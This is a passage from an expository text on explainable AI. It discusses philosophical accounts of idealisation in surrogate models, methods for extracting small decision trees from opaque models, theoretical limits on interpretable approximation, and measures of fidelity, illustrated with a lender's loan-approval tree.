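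He is right about the purpose. The lender's tree is small so that people can follow it, and faster computers will not help them follow a larger one. But his argument assumes that correcting an idealisation means correcting all of it. Luo and Chua call this full de-idealisation and argue that scientists never achieve it, because they have no complete representation of the world to return to. Sommerfeld, for example, corrected one assumption in Bohr's model of the atom but still treated the proton as having no internal structure. *Deidealization* (2019) also rejects the idea that scientists can simply reverse an idealisation, and treats correcting models as creative work.

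Partial correction is easy with a tree. If the analyst adds a fourth question, about years in the current job, and the number of matching outputs rises from 900 to 930, she learns roughly how many matches the smaller tree loses by leaving that question out. She can still give applicants the three-question tree.

Even a fully corrected tree, large enough to match the network's outputs on every possible application, would reach those outputs by different steps. In Norton's terms, its description of the outputs would be exact, but it would still be a second system. The surrogate is therefore not temporary in the way a Galilean idealisation is, but the analyst can check it by the same gradual corrections.

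Páez denies that surrogates are Aristotelian because of the Rashomon effect: several surrogates can do equally well. A minimalist model has to identify the factors that make the difference, and he thinks only one set of factors is correct. He therefore concludes that surrogates do not identify the difference-makers. In support, he quotes Letham and colleagues, who warn that "we cannot expect uniqueness" from interpretable models.

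However, Letham and colleagues were writing about models that predict outcomes from data, such as their rules for stroke risk. When two facts in a fixed set of records usually occur together, a model can use either one, and it may be impossible to tell from the records which of them matters. With an opaque model, an analyst can also run experiments. She can raise the savings in one application from £1,000 to £6,000, leave the years of employment alone and run the network again. If the output never changes when she does this, savings make no difference to the network, however closely a tree with a question about savings matches it. Two trees with the same fidelity can therefore differ in whether they use inputs that affect the network's output.

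Experiments do not always single out one tree. Suppose the network refuses anyone who has either a recent bankruptcy or a court judgment for debt. For an applicant with both, the output changes only when the analyst removes both. One tree might include the bankruptcy and another the judgment, and each would give a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. The trees differ because the network has two sufficient grounds for refusing this applicant, and both factors are real. Strevens's standard requires the named factors to be real, and it is hard to see why it should also require that there be only one way to name them. Páez's argument shows that a successful method for building surrogates may fail to produce a minimalist model, but it does not rule out that some surrogates are minimalist models.

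Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, raise a harder problem. Scientists who simplify a physical process choose what to leave out and usually have some idea of how much it matters. With a deep neural network, they argue, nobody knows how the inputs become the output, so nobody can say when the omitted features might start to matter. Experiments on the network help, since the analyst knows all 300 inputs and can vary each one. But she cannot try every combination, so her claim that an input makes no difference always rests on a sample. Even if every input were yes-or-no, there would be 2<sup>300</sup> possible applications, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

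### Fleisher's defence of explanation methods

Páez thinks surrogates are valuable even though they are neither kind of idealisation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simple explanation models on the grounds that they are idealisations. He is answering what he calls the rationalisation objection, which he finds in work by Babic and colleagues and by Cynthia Rudin, who would rather replace opaque models than explain them. According to this objection, an explanation model offers a plausible story instead of the real reasons, because it calculates its outputs differently from the opaque model and sometimes gets different results. Fleisher accepts both differences but rejects the conclusion, because students learn something about gases from the gas law even though it also misdescribes how gases work and gives slightly wrong results.

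Fleisher distinguishes idealisations from mere mistakes by looking for three benefits that a false assumption can bring. Most obviously, it can make the model simple enough to understand. It can also mark a factor as unimportant by giving it a plainly false value, as physicists do when they set the interactions between gas particles to zero. Fleisher calls this flagging. Finally, it can bring out one causal pattern by suppressing others. For example, vampire bats that have fed will share blood with those that have not, and biologists explain how this could evolve with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Sexual reproduction and limited numbers affect real bats, but including them would make it harder to see how sharing is beneficial in the long run.

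Fleisher finds all three benefits in LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method for fitting a local linear formula. When the input is a photograph, LIME greys out the parts that hardly affected the output. In one example, a classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies turned out to rely on the snow in the background.

Simplicity is weak evidence on its own, as Fleisher admits, because mistakes can also make a model simpler. The other two benefits raise a further difficulty because they give opposite meanings to an omission. An input may be missing from a model because it makes no difference, or because it does make a difference and the modeller wanted to set it aside. Biologists can tell which reason applies to the bats because they know that bats reproduce sexually. A loan applicant who sees that the lender's tree omits her years of employment doesn't know enough to tell, so she can't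 learn anything from the omission until the lender explains it.

Fleisher concludes that explanation models can in principle provide understanding, but he allows that successful uses may be rare at present, because different methods often disagree about the same output and people can manipulate some of them. A lender therefore needs to know whether its own surrogate provides that understanding.

### Sullivan's framework

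Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows at most that explanation methods aim at minimalist idealisation, not that they achieve it. Her framework, SIDEs (separating idealisation from deceptive explanations), is a way to find out whether they do.

An evaluator starts with the surrogate's purpose, which determines which aspects of the opaque model people need to know about. She then identifies the idealisation practice, which is the method of distortion and its justification. Each practice is governed by values, called its ideals. The ideals of minimalist idealisation, for example, are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers. The evaluator turns these ideals into rules that a surrogate can pass or fail, and finally examines the explanation that users see. A surrogate can fail at any of these stages, or because two of them do not fit together.

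Sullivan suggests three possible rules for minimalist idealisation. In the table, *f* is the opaque model, *g* is the surrogate and *X* is the full set of inputs.

| Rule | Requirement | Meaning for the lender's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Map | *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x* | The tree's output matches the network's for every applicant |
| Elimination | *f*(*X* − *Y*) = *f*(*X*) for every group *Y* of inputs that *g* treats as irrelevant | Removing facts that the tree ignores never changes the network's output |
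| Probabilistic | One of the other rules holds with a probability above a threshold *t* | For example, the outputs match for more than 85 per cent of applicants |

The map rule is too strict for most idealisations. The gas law would fail it because no real gas obeys the law exactly. The rule is also too weak in another way, because it would pass a surrogate that matched every output while using the wrong inputs. Elimination is closer to Strevens's idea because it tests the surrogate's omissions directly. The probabilistic version is easier to pass, but Sullivan warns that a user may want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

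She applies the framework to LIME and to SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Both fail the map rule. She cites a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which even the best method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the opaque model. Her evidence on elimination is less direct, since she knew of no experiment that tested it. Slack and colleagues had hidden the most important input from both methods, and other researchers had found that tiny changes to an input could alter an explanation considerably. These results show that the methods can go badly wrong, especially when someone sets out to fool them, but not how often they name the wrong inputs for an ordinary model.

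Sullivan makes a different case against counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have reversed an output, such as another £2,000 in savings. Their supporters claim that they cannot be false, because they come from the opaque model. Sullivan replies that somebody still has to select one change from many, and that the right selection depends on the purpose. Advice on how to get a loan should mention only things the applicant can change. If the applicant's age made the biggest difference, the advice will leave out the main reason for the refusal. That omission is acceptable unless the lender presents the advice as an explanation, which would be deceptive.

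Good advice must also account for how the inputs affect one another in the world. An applicant who hears that her debts are too high may pay them off with her savings, and then be refused for having too little saved. To avoid this, the lender would need a model of how debts, savings and income influence each other. Sullivan cites a survey by Karimi and colleagues which found that most work on this kind of advice does not aim for one.

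These methods fail by the standard of minimalist idealisation, which Sullivan adopts as a working hypothesis. A method that fails by that standard could still succeed as part of a multiple-model idealisation, in which several models each capture one aspect of the target. Chemists, for example, use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Using several explanation methods together would also make them harder to manipulate, since attacks designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and there is evidence that seeing several at once can confuse people. Sullivan therefore thinks the approach may suit only engineers auditing a model. She also considers whether explanation methods follow a new idealisation practice of their own, and insists that anyone who claims this must justify the practice as well as name it.

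### Checking the lender's tree

Suppose the lender wants to show applicants which facts generally separate approvals from refusals. A minimalist idealisation suits this purpose, because the tree can leave out any fact that seldom changes the network's output. For example, it drops how long the applicant has been in her current job.

The elimination rule calls for removing this input, but a network needs a value for every input, so the analyst must replace it. For each of the 1,000 applicants, she substitutes the years of employment of another applicant of similar age, which avoids impossible cases such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in one job. She leaves everything else unchanged and runs the network again. If the output changes for six applicants, the omission is probably acceptable for this purpose. A change for 80 would make it unacceptable, even though the tree still matches the network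 for 900 of the original applications.

She should also check which applicants are affected. Six changes in 1,000 would be much more serious if all six were among the 20 self-employed people in the sample, because the network's output would then depend on years of employment for nearly a third of that group. The nitrogen model had a similar fault, because its error fell on one of the groups that people were comparing.

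Testing one dropped input at a time can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Years in the job and years at the same address may be interchangeable to the network, so that neither has an effect unless both change. The analyst therefore also replaces all the dropped inputs at once with those of another applicant who has the same answers to the tree's questions. If each replacement alone changed fewer than ten outputs but the joint replacement changed 120, the dropped inputs matter in combination. She can then look for a fourth question that accounts for most of those changes.

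The inputs that the tree keeps need a similar test. The network refused 141 applicants who had missed a payment and lacked savings. The analyst raises their savings above six months of instalments and changes nothing else. If the network then approves 120 of them, savings belong in the tree. If it approves only five, savings are a proxy for something else, and most applicants who saved more because of the tree would still be refused.

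When the lender publishes the tree, it should say that the tree is a simplification, list the main facts the tree leaves out, and report how often each one changed the output. A regulator looking for an unlawful criterion would need a stricter limit than six changed outputs in 1,000.

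## Building a small transparent surrogate, and when none exists

An analyst building a small surrogate makes most of the important choices before fitting it. She picks a family of simple models, such as decision trees, and a distribution of inputs on which the surrogate should imitate the network. She then runs inputs from that distribution through the network and records each output as a label. Finally, she fits the simple model to these labels, as she would to real outcomes, while limiting its size so that people can follow it.

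*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* condenses this recipe into one formula. For an opaque model *f*, the analyst looks for the surrogate *g* in her chosen family that minimises

*L*(*g*, *f*) + *λR*(*g*),

where *L* measures how much the two models disagree, *R* measures the size of the surrogate and *λ* is the price of size. Suppose *L* is the share of applicants on whom the lender's two models disagree, *R* is the number of questions and *λ* is 0.01. The three-question tree scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. The four-question tree, which matched the network for 930 applicants in 1,000, scores 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.11 and wins. At a price of 0.04 per question the scores are 0.22 and 0.23, and the smaller tree wins. The formula does not fix the price, which depends on how much fidelity the lender will give up to spare its readers a question.

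### Choosing a family

A linear formula with a few whole-number weights, often called a scoring system, is perhaps the easiest model to use. Hospitals use scoring systems to estimate the risk of death in intensive care. Their weakness is that the effect of one fact cannot depend on another. In the lender's tree, savings affect the output only for applicants who have missed a payment, but a scoring system has to give savings the same weight for everyone.

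Trees handle this easily, because each branch can have its own questions, and a large enough tree can represent any function of yes-or-no inputs. Trees are clumsier than formulas for some other rules. If the network approved everyone whose savings exceeded their debts, a formula could subtract debts from savings, but a tree that compares one input at a time with a fixed number would have to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase.

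A rule list looks shorter than a tree, but a reader has to remember the earlier rules to interpret the later ones. Some rule-list algorithms also need the analyst to divide continuous inputs, such as age, into bands first. A decision diagram, which is a less familiar option, is a tree whose branches can rejoin further down, so it can represent some patterns much more compactly.

### Growing a tree by querying the model

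Fitting a tree to existing records is difficult in practice because each question divides the records, leaving very few from which to choose the lower questions. If 1,000 applicants are spread evenly over 16 branches, each branch has about 62.

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this with an algorithm called TREPAN. Since they could run the network on any input, they could make up new cases for a branch that was short of them. TREPAN generates cases that satisfy all the conditions on the way to the branch, gets their labels from the network, and considers at least a set number of cases before choosing each question (1,000 in their experiments). It next expands the branch with the largest value of

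reach × (1 − fidelity),

which is the estimated share of all cases that both reach the branch and get the wrong output there. A branch with 30 per cent of the cases and 90 per cent fidelity scores 0.03, so it takes priority over one with 5 per cent of the cases and 60 per cent fidelity, which scores 0.02.

TREPAN's questions could be more complicated than the lender's, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold. In four problems, including heart disease and votes in Congress, trees with at most 15 questions matched their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of the test cases. On the heart data, the network classified 84.5 per cent of patients correctly and the extracted tree 81.8 per cent, while a tree that a standard algorithm learned from the records alone managed 71.0 per cent. The extracted tree apparently did better than the standard one because the network had smoothed out some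 of the noise in the records.

TREPAN draws the value of each input separately, so it can produce a 19-year-old with a large pension. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead model how the inputs vary together by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training records. This describes the population as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own weight, centre and spread. One cloud might cover young tenants with small savings and another older homeowners with large ones.

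To sample within a branch, their algorithm first works out how much of each cloud satisfies the branch's conditions. Suppose two clouds have equal weight, with average savings of £2,000 (standard deviation £1,000) in the first and £8,000 (standard deviation £2,000) in the second. If the branch requires savings of at most £3,000, about 84 per cent of the first cloud qualifies but only 0.6 per cent of the second. The algorithm therefore takes more than 99 per cent of its new applicants from the first cloud, and draws their savings from the part of that cloud's bell curve below £3,000.

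Breiman and Shang's earlier method, born-again trees, draws cases from the whole population and discards those that fail the conditions. To collect 1,000 cases for a branch that one applicant in 500 reaches, it would need about 500,000 draws, while direct sampling needs 1,000.

The mixture is still a crude picture of a population. The inputs are independent within each cloud, and a bell curve fits a yes-or-no input poorly because most of the curve lies on values that no real record contains. Bastani and colleagues list richer input distributions as future work.

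### One split in numbers

Once the new cases have their labels, the algorithm has to choose a question. It uses the Gini impurity, which is zero when all the cases in a group have the same label and highest when the labels are evenly mixed. For a group in which the network approves a share *p* and refuses the rest, the impurity is

1 − *p*<sup>2</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

Suppose the lender's analyst reaches the branch for applicants who missed a payment and generates 100 such applicants. The network approves 40 and refuses 60, so the impurity is 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.48. She compares two possible questions.

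| Question | Answer | Approved | Refused | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would savings cover six months of instalments? | No | 3 | 47 | 0.113 |
| | Yes | 37 | 13 | 0.385 |
| Two years or more in the current job? | No | 12 | 28 | 0.420 |
| | Yes | 28 | 32 | 0.498 |

The gain of a question is the impurity before the split minus the average impurity of the groups after it, with each group weighted by its size. For savings this is 0.48 − (0.5 × 0.113) − (0.5 × 0.385), or about 0.23. For years in the job it is about 0.01, so the analyst chooses savings. Each new branch gets the majority output of its group, "refuse" without the savings and "approve" with them.

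To choose which branch to split next, the algorithm multiplies each gain by the share of the population that reaches the branch. If 30 per cent of applicants have missed a payment, the weighted gain from the savings question is about 0.07, and the algorithm makes this split if no other branch has a larger one. It stops when the tree reaches its size limit or when the best available gain is zero.

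The method is greedy, so it picks the best question at each point without considering what later questions might add. Bastani and colleagues still got higher fidelity from it than from CART, the standard greedy tree algorithm, on all 12 further combinations of data and opaque model. The margin was sometimes tiny, as on breast cancer data with a neural network, where the fidelity scores were 0.956 and 0.949. It was larger on prostate cancer data with a random forest, where they were 0.900 and 0.818.

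An analyst can now have a language model build the surrogate instead of using a fixed algorithm. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a language model that built surrogates of 32 medical models with only a tool for running them. The language model's runs took a median of 16 minutes. By one common measure, its surrogate was more faithful than an analyst's for 28 of the 32 models, and it did worst on neural networks.

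### The diabetes tree

The main test of Bastani and colleagues' method produced the diabetes tree, the one clear surrogate among Páez's three paradigm cases. The data came from the electronic records of 578 patients of one healthcare provider, with 404 used for training and 174 for testing. The 384 inputs were mostly diagnoses and prescriptions, along with age and sex. The opaque model was a random forest that sorted patients into high and low risk of type 2 diabetes.

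The forest was not very good at this, with an F1 score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The F1 score combines the share of flagged patients who have the condition with the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Only 11.8 per cent of the patients had diabetes, or about 20 in a test group of this size. A model that flagged five people, three of them correctly, and missed the other 17 would score 0.24. A later draft by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, describes the forest more favourably, reporting 382 inputs and a 0.84 chance that the forest ranks a random patient with diabetes above a random patient without. Both figures can be right, because a model can rank patients well but set the cutoff between high and low risk badly.

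The extracted tree has 31 nodes (15 questions and 16 outputs). On a measure suited to rankings, its fidelity to the forest was 0.94, compared with 0.85 for a rule list and 0.87 for an ordinary tree. The tree therefore described the forest well, and it was useful because it exposed one of the forest's serious faults.

The first question in the tree is whether the patient is over 50, and patients who aren't get "low risk". For older patients with high cholesterol, the tree has a series of odd questions about a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain, blood in the urine and arthritis medication. A patient with any of these gets "low risk", and a patient with none gets "high risk". Physicians who saw the tree knew of no reason why a nail infection would protect against diabetes. They suggested that patients with more diagnoses had seen a doctor more recently, and that the doctor had probably advised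 them on diet and exercise.

Bastani and colleagues checked that the pattern was present in the forest and the data, not just in the tree. They then looked at 9,370 patients of 375 other providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in patients who had not visited their provider in the past year than in those who had visited once. The forest had the same kind of fault as the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as safer. A clinic that used the forest to decide who needed help might withdraw help from the patients who had been benefiting from it.

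### Whether there is one toy model of the forest

A second run of the algorithm on the same forest draws different random cases and may produce a different tree. To measure this variation, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees and compared every pair position by position, counting two nodes as equal if they had the same input and cut-off. On average, 52 per cent of nodes matched with 2,000 samples per question, and 67 per cent with 20,000. For Breiman and Shang's method, the figures were 22 and 25 per cent.

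Even with 20,000 samples for each question, a third of the nodes changed from one run to the next. Depending on the run, a physician reading the tree might have puzzled over the nail infection or over something else.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the variation disappears as the number of samples grows, because the extracted tree approaches the one the greedy method would build with unlimited data, provided that no two questions are exactly tied for best. But that limiting tree is unique only for a given input distribution, size limit and measure of gain. For comparison, they also extracted a rule list from the same forest. It first labels everyone under 41 "low risk", then labels anyone else who takes the painkiller tramadol "high risk". A 45-year-old on tramadol is high risk according to the rule list but low risk according to the tree, so at least one of them misrepresents the forest.

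Counting nodes can also exaggerate the differences. The lender's refusals for missed payments and low savings would be the same if the tree had the savings question first, yet every node in the reordered part would count as a mismatch. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, call two trees decision equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, whatever their structure. This is quick to check. Two trees differ if an end point of one and an end point of the other can apply to the same case but have different outputs, and two trees with 16 end points each have only 256 pairs of end points to examine.

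The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the size of the collection, so McTavish and colleagues keep a short list of test inputs on which all the distinct trees found so far give different patterns of outputs. A new tree then needs a full comparison with at most one earlier tree, the one with the same pattern. With a method like this, an analyst could extract ten trees and count how many different descriptions of the forest she has. If all ten were equivalent, she could speak of "the" toy model for her settings and choose the clearest layout. Otherwise she should say "a" toy model and place the most trust in the questions that recur across the trees.

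### A function that no small tree can imitate

All this assumes that a small tree can come close to the opaque model, but sometimes none can. The standard example is parity, a function of *n* yes-or-no inputs that outputs "odd" if the number of yeses is odd and "even" otherwise. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, any tree with fewer than *n* questions on its longest path agrees with parity exactly half the time, no better than guessing.

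To prove this, consider any end point of such a tree. The path to it has fewer than *n* questions, so at least one input does not appear on the path. Pair each case that reaches this end point with the case that differs from it only in that input. Both cases reach this end point, so the tree gives them the same output. But changing one input changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so parity gives them different outputs, and the tree is right about exactly one case in each pair. Since all cases are equally likely, the tree is right half the time at this end point. The same is true of every other end point, and therefore of the whole tree.

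A tree that reproduces parity exactly has to test every input on every path, so for 20 inputs it needs 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, end points. Accuracy does not improve gradually as the tree gets deeper, and a tree 19 questions deep, with half a million end points, still does no better than chance.

Parity is simple to describe, though, since it is just whether the number of yeses is odd. A decision diagram can compute it for 20 inputs with 39 nodes, because branches can merge when their counts so far are both odd or both even. The failure is a limitation of trees of this kind, so an analyst whose trees all do badly should try another family of models before concluding that the network has no simple description.

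The result also depends on the input distribution. If each of the 20 inputs is "yes" only 1 per cent of the time, most cases have no yeses, and a tree with no questions, which always outputs "even", is right about 83 per cent of the time. It would be a faithful surrogate by that measure, but readers would learn nothing about parity from it.

Small versions of parity can occur in practice. Suppose the network approves applicants when two records of their employment match (both "employed" or both "not employed"). A tree with three questions on two levels reproduces this rule exactly, but a greedy algorithm may never find it. If the four combinations are equally common, neither record alone helps predict the output, so each possible first question has zero gain and the algorithm stops without choosing one. With a finite sample, the gains would not be exactly zero, and the first question would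 depend on chance. In their later draft, Bastani and colleagues prove that their method recovers any function of yes-or-no inputs if the tree is deep enough, but they assume that the best question is always better than the next best by a fixed margin, which is false for parity at the first question.

### The three-way theorem

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) go beyond the parity example to study which functions small trees can approximate. They fix an opaque model *c* with two possible outputs and a class *H* of simple questions, and measure a tree by its depth, the number of questions on its longest path. The error *ε* is the share of cases on which the tree and *c* disagree.

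They call *c* approximable if, for every input distribution and every *ε* above zero, some finite tree of questions from *H*, of any depth, has an error of at most *ε*. It is interpretable if the depth needed also has a limit that depends only on *ε* and holds whenever *ε* is small enough for the given distribution. It is uniformly interpretable if the limit holds for every distribution and every *ε*.

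One might expect many grades between these, with some models needing trees whose depth grows slowly as the error shrinks and others needing trees that grow fast. Bressan and colleagues prove that there are none. As long as the questions are simple in a technical sense (the class *H* has finite VC dimension, which limits the number of ways its questions can divide a set of points), exactly one of three things is true:

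1. *c* is not approximable.
2. *c* is approximable but not interpretable.
3. *c* is uniformly interpretable, and a single depth is enough for every distribution and every error above zero.

They illustrate the three cases with a disk in the plane, or a ball in higher dimensions. The model outputs "yes" for points inside the disk and "no" for points outside. If a tree can only test whether a point is to the left or right of some vertical line, the disk is not approximable. The centre of the disk and a point directly above the disk are on the same side of every vertical line, so any such tree gives them the same output. If a distribution puts half its weight on each of these points, every such tree is wrong half the time.

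If *H* includes every straight line, or half-space in higher dimensions, the disk is approximable, because trees can cut out a polygon as close to it as we like. But the disk is not interpretable, because no fixed polygon works for every distribution. If nearly all the cases lie close to the disk's edge, a polygon that was accurate on another distribution gets many of them wrong, and the tree needs a polygon with more sides.

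In the third case, no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the disk. A polygon whose boundary lies within that ring correctly classifies every input that can occur. Eight sides are enough if the ring's width is one-tenth of the disk's radius, and 23 are enough if it is one-hundredth of the radius. The number of sides needed depends on the ring's width but not on where the inputs fall outside the ring.

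The lender approves applicants whose savings exceed their debts, so the boundary is diagonal. If each question in a tree compares one input with a fixed number, no small tree can approximate this rule for every set of applicants. Many applicants could lie along the boundary, alternately just above and just below it. A tree with a fixed number of questions divides the boundary into a fixed number of stretches and cannot separate the alternating applicants within a long stretch, so its error approaches one half as the number of applicants grows. If a question can compare savings with debts directly, one question is enough.

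### Why there is nothing in between

The proof assumes only that there is some depth *d* such that, for every input distribution, a tree of depth *d* agrees with *c* on at least 60 per cent of cases. Bressan and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player picks difficult inputs and the other picks trees. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player can draw trees at random, with fixed probabilities, so that the drawn tree gives the right output for each input with a probability of at least 60 per cent. The majority vote of enough trees drawn this way is right on every input in a finite sample. The number of trees needed does not depend on the distribution or on *ε*, and a large enough sample represents the whole distribution.

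A vote among trees can be converted into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then labeling each final leaf with the majority output. If *r* trees of depth at most *d* vote, the single tree has depth at most *rd*, which is the constant in the third case.

If the modest requirement fails, then for every depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth do badly. There is then a mixture of these distributions for which no fixed depth is enough, which gives the second case. Even a weak guarantee that holds for all distributions therefore implies a very strong one.

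The theorem is of limited help to the lender because the constant depth need not be small. A vote of 25 trees, each with a depth of three, becomes a single tree with a depth of up to 75, which nobody could read. If the lender's 300 inputs were all yes-or-no facts, its network would fall into the third case because a tree that tested all 300 would match it on every input. Parity with 20 inputs is in the third case for the same reason, with a constant of 20 and about a million end points. The distinction between the cases therefore matters mainly for continuous inputs.

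The theorem is also stricter than the lender needs, because it covers every distribution and every level of error. The lender has one population of applicants and may be content with 90 per cent, so a network in the second case could still have an excellent small surrogate for that population. The theorem concerns only whether trees exist, and Bressan and colleagues leave open how to find them and how much data or computing that would take. For question classes with infinite VC dimension, they show that the depth grows at most with the logarithm of 1/*ε*, but they do not know whether a constant depth would be enough.

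### The cost of finding a small tree

A small tree that reproduces an opaque model may exist and still be hard to find. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proves that finding a tree of a given size with a small fixed error is NP-hard, even for an analyst who knows that some tree of that size reproduces the model and who can run the model on any input. If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, as most computer scientists believe, then no algorithm can find such a tree quickly for every model as the number of input variables grows.

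The result holds even if the analyst has a complete description of the model and the input distribution, so looking inside the model does not remove the difficulty in general. The proof uses functions that encode networks of points and lines. Such a function has a small tree only if a few points touch all the lines, and finding those points is a well-known hard problem.

These are worst cases, and the problem becomes much easier under either of two assumptions. The first is that all inputs are equally likely. An algorithm by Blanc and colleagues then takes only slightly longer than polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size), but real applicants are not spread evenly over all possible applications. The second is that the network's internal numbers already encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear way. Under that assumption, *Towards a theory of model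 distillation* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for turning the network into a tree, but an analyst with access only to the outputs cannot use it.

These results are less discouraging for something as small as a toy model. Suppose the lender's 300 inputs are yes-or-no facts and the analyst wants the best tree with one question at the top and one on each side. For each of the 300 possible first questions, she can separately choose the best second question for each side from the remaining 299. That makes 300 × 2 × 299, or 179,400, checks on her 1,000 labelled applicants, which a laptop can do in seconds. The search would find the rule about matching employment records that a greedy algorithm misses. If the best tree matched the network for only 700 of the 1,000 applicants, she would also know to stop looking for a better tree of this shape on that sample.

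The same search for a full tree with four levels and 15 questions takes about 63 billion checks. Modern solvers avoid most of them by storing partial results and skipping parts of the search that cannot contain the best tree. Researchers designed these solvers to fit trees to real outcomes, but as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out, an analyst can give them the opaque model's outputs instead.

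### Exact copies

Some researchers want a surrogate that always gives the same output as its target. This is possible for random forests, since a forest's output is already a vote among trees. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents an algorithm that turns a forest into the smallest single tree with the same output for every input. Despite the similar name, this algorithm has little in common with Breiman and Shang's method.

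The smallest tree can still be very large. According to *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023), a forest of *ℓ* trees with at most *s* questions each always has an equivalent tree with at most (*s* + 1)<sup>*ℓ*</sup> − 1 questions. For ten trees the size of the lender's, that limit is 4<sup>10</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575. Many forests can be matched by much smaller trees, but the same paper proves that some forests are exponentially smaller than any single tree that matches them. However, *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) cites a proof that the smallest exact tree is never deeper than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, although finding that tree is NP-hard.

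Even checking whether a finished tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard, although comparing two single trees is easy. Simplifying one tree as far as possible without changing any output is also NP-hard, but McTavish and colleagues show that it is feasible for shallow trees. They removed more than 15 per cent of the leaves from many small ensembles without changing any predictions.

Much of an exact copy's size comes from detail that hardly matters. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* reports that the exact trees had many regions that reproduced the forest's behaviour but did not help to classify real cases. Pruning those regions made the trees much simpler on six data sets without worsening their predictions. The pruned trees were no longer exact copies, so anyone who used them to explain the forest would again have to report how often the two disagreed. A compromise is to demand exact agreement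 only for plausible inputs. For example, a lender could require it for every application that resembles a real one, but not for an application from a 19-year-old with a large pension.

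## Measuring fidelity and setting a threshold

The lender's tree matched the network for 900 of 1,000 applicants, but nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the tree is good enough to use. The 100 mismatches might be spread evenly across applicants or concentrated in one group, and the consequences for the people who rely on the tree might be serious or negligible.

### Four measures

The figure of 90 per cent is an agreement rate. For a surrogate *g*, an opaque model *f* and *n* test cases,

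agreement = (number of cases with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *n*.

When there are only two possible outputs, Bastani and colleagues use the F1 score instead, with the opaque model's labels in place of the true outcomes. The analyst chooses the label she cares about, such as "refuse", and calculates

F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *S* + *O*),

where *B* is the number of applicants whom both models refuse, *S* the number whom only the surrogate refuses, and *O* the number whom only the opaque model refuses. Suppose the network refused 300 of the 1,000 applicants and the tree refused 280, with 240 in common. Then *S* is 40 and *O* is 60, which makes up the 100 mismatches, and F1 is 480/580, or 0.83. The 660 applicants whom both models approved do not enter the formula.

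Many opaque models produce a number, such as a probability of repayment, and only later turn it into a label. For these the usual measure is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))<sup>2</sup>,

which is zero for a perfect copy and penalises large gaps heavily. Its size depends on the units, so it needs something to compare it with. In one of Bastani and colleagues' tests, a random forest predicted the fuel economy of cars with an MSE of 8.62, and the extracted tree's MSE relative to the forest was 2.29. Taking square roots, the forest was typically about 2.9 miles per gallon away from the real cars, and the tree about 1.5 miles per gallon away from the forest.

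R² compares the error with how much the opaque model's outputs vary:

R² = 1 − MSE / (variance of *f*'s outputs).

R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always gives the opaque model's average output. Suppose a surrogate's predicted probabilities typically differ from the opaque model's by 5 percentage points, so the MSE is 25. If the opaque model's outputs have a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 1 − 25/400, or 0.94. If the opaque model gives nearly everyone a similar probability, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the same error gives an R² of only 0.31.

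### Base rates and chance agreement

A surrogate can have a high agreement rate without representing anything about its target. Suppose an opaque model flags 11.8 per cent of patients as high risk, which was the share of patients with diabetes in the data behind the diabetes tree. A surrogate that always outputs "low risk" agrees with this model for 88.2 per cent of patients. Its F1 score for the "high risk" label is zero, because it never flags anyone, which makes *B* zero. Its F1 score for the "low risk" label is 0.94, so an F1 score means little unless the analyst reports which label it is for.

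Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists developed to compare human raters, corrects for this kind of agreement. It is

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *a* is the agreement rate and *c* is the agreement that two models would reach by chance if each gave out its labels at its usual rate but independently of the other. For the surrogate that always outputs "low risk", *a* and *c* are both 0.882, so kappa is zero. The lender's tree refuses 28 per cent of applicants and the network 30 per cent, so *c* is 0.28 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.70, or 0.588, and kappa is 0.76. If each model had refused only 100 applicants, with 50 in common, the agreement rate would still have been 90 per cent but kappa would have been 0.44.

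Comparing the surrogate with the best constant answer also helps. Always answering "approve" would match the network for 700 applicants and differ from it for 300. The tree's three questions reduce the mismatches from 300 to 100.

### Fidelity within groups

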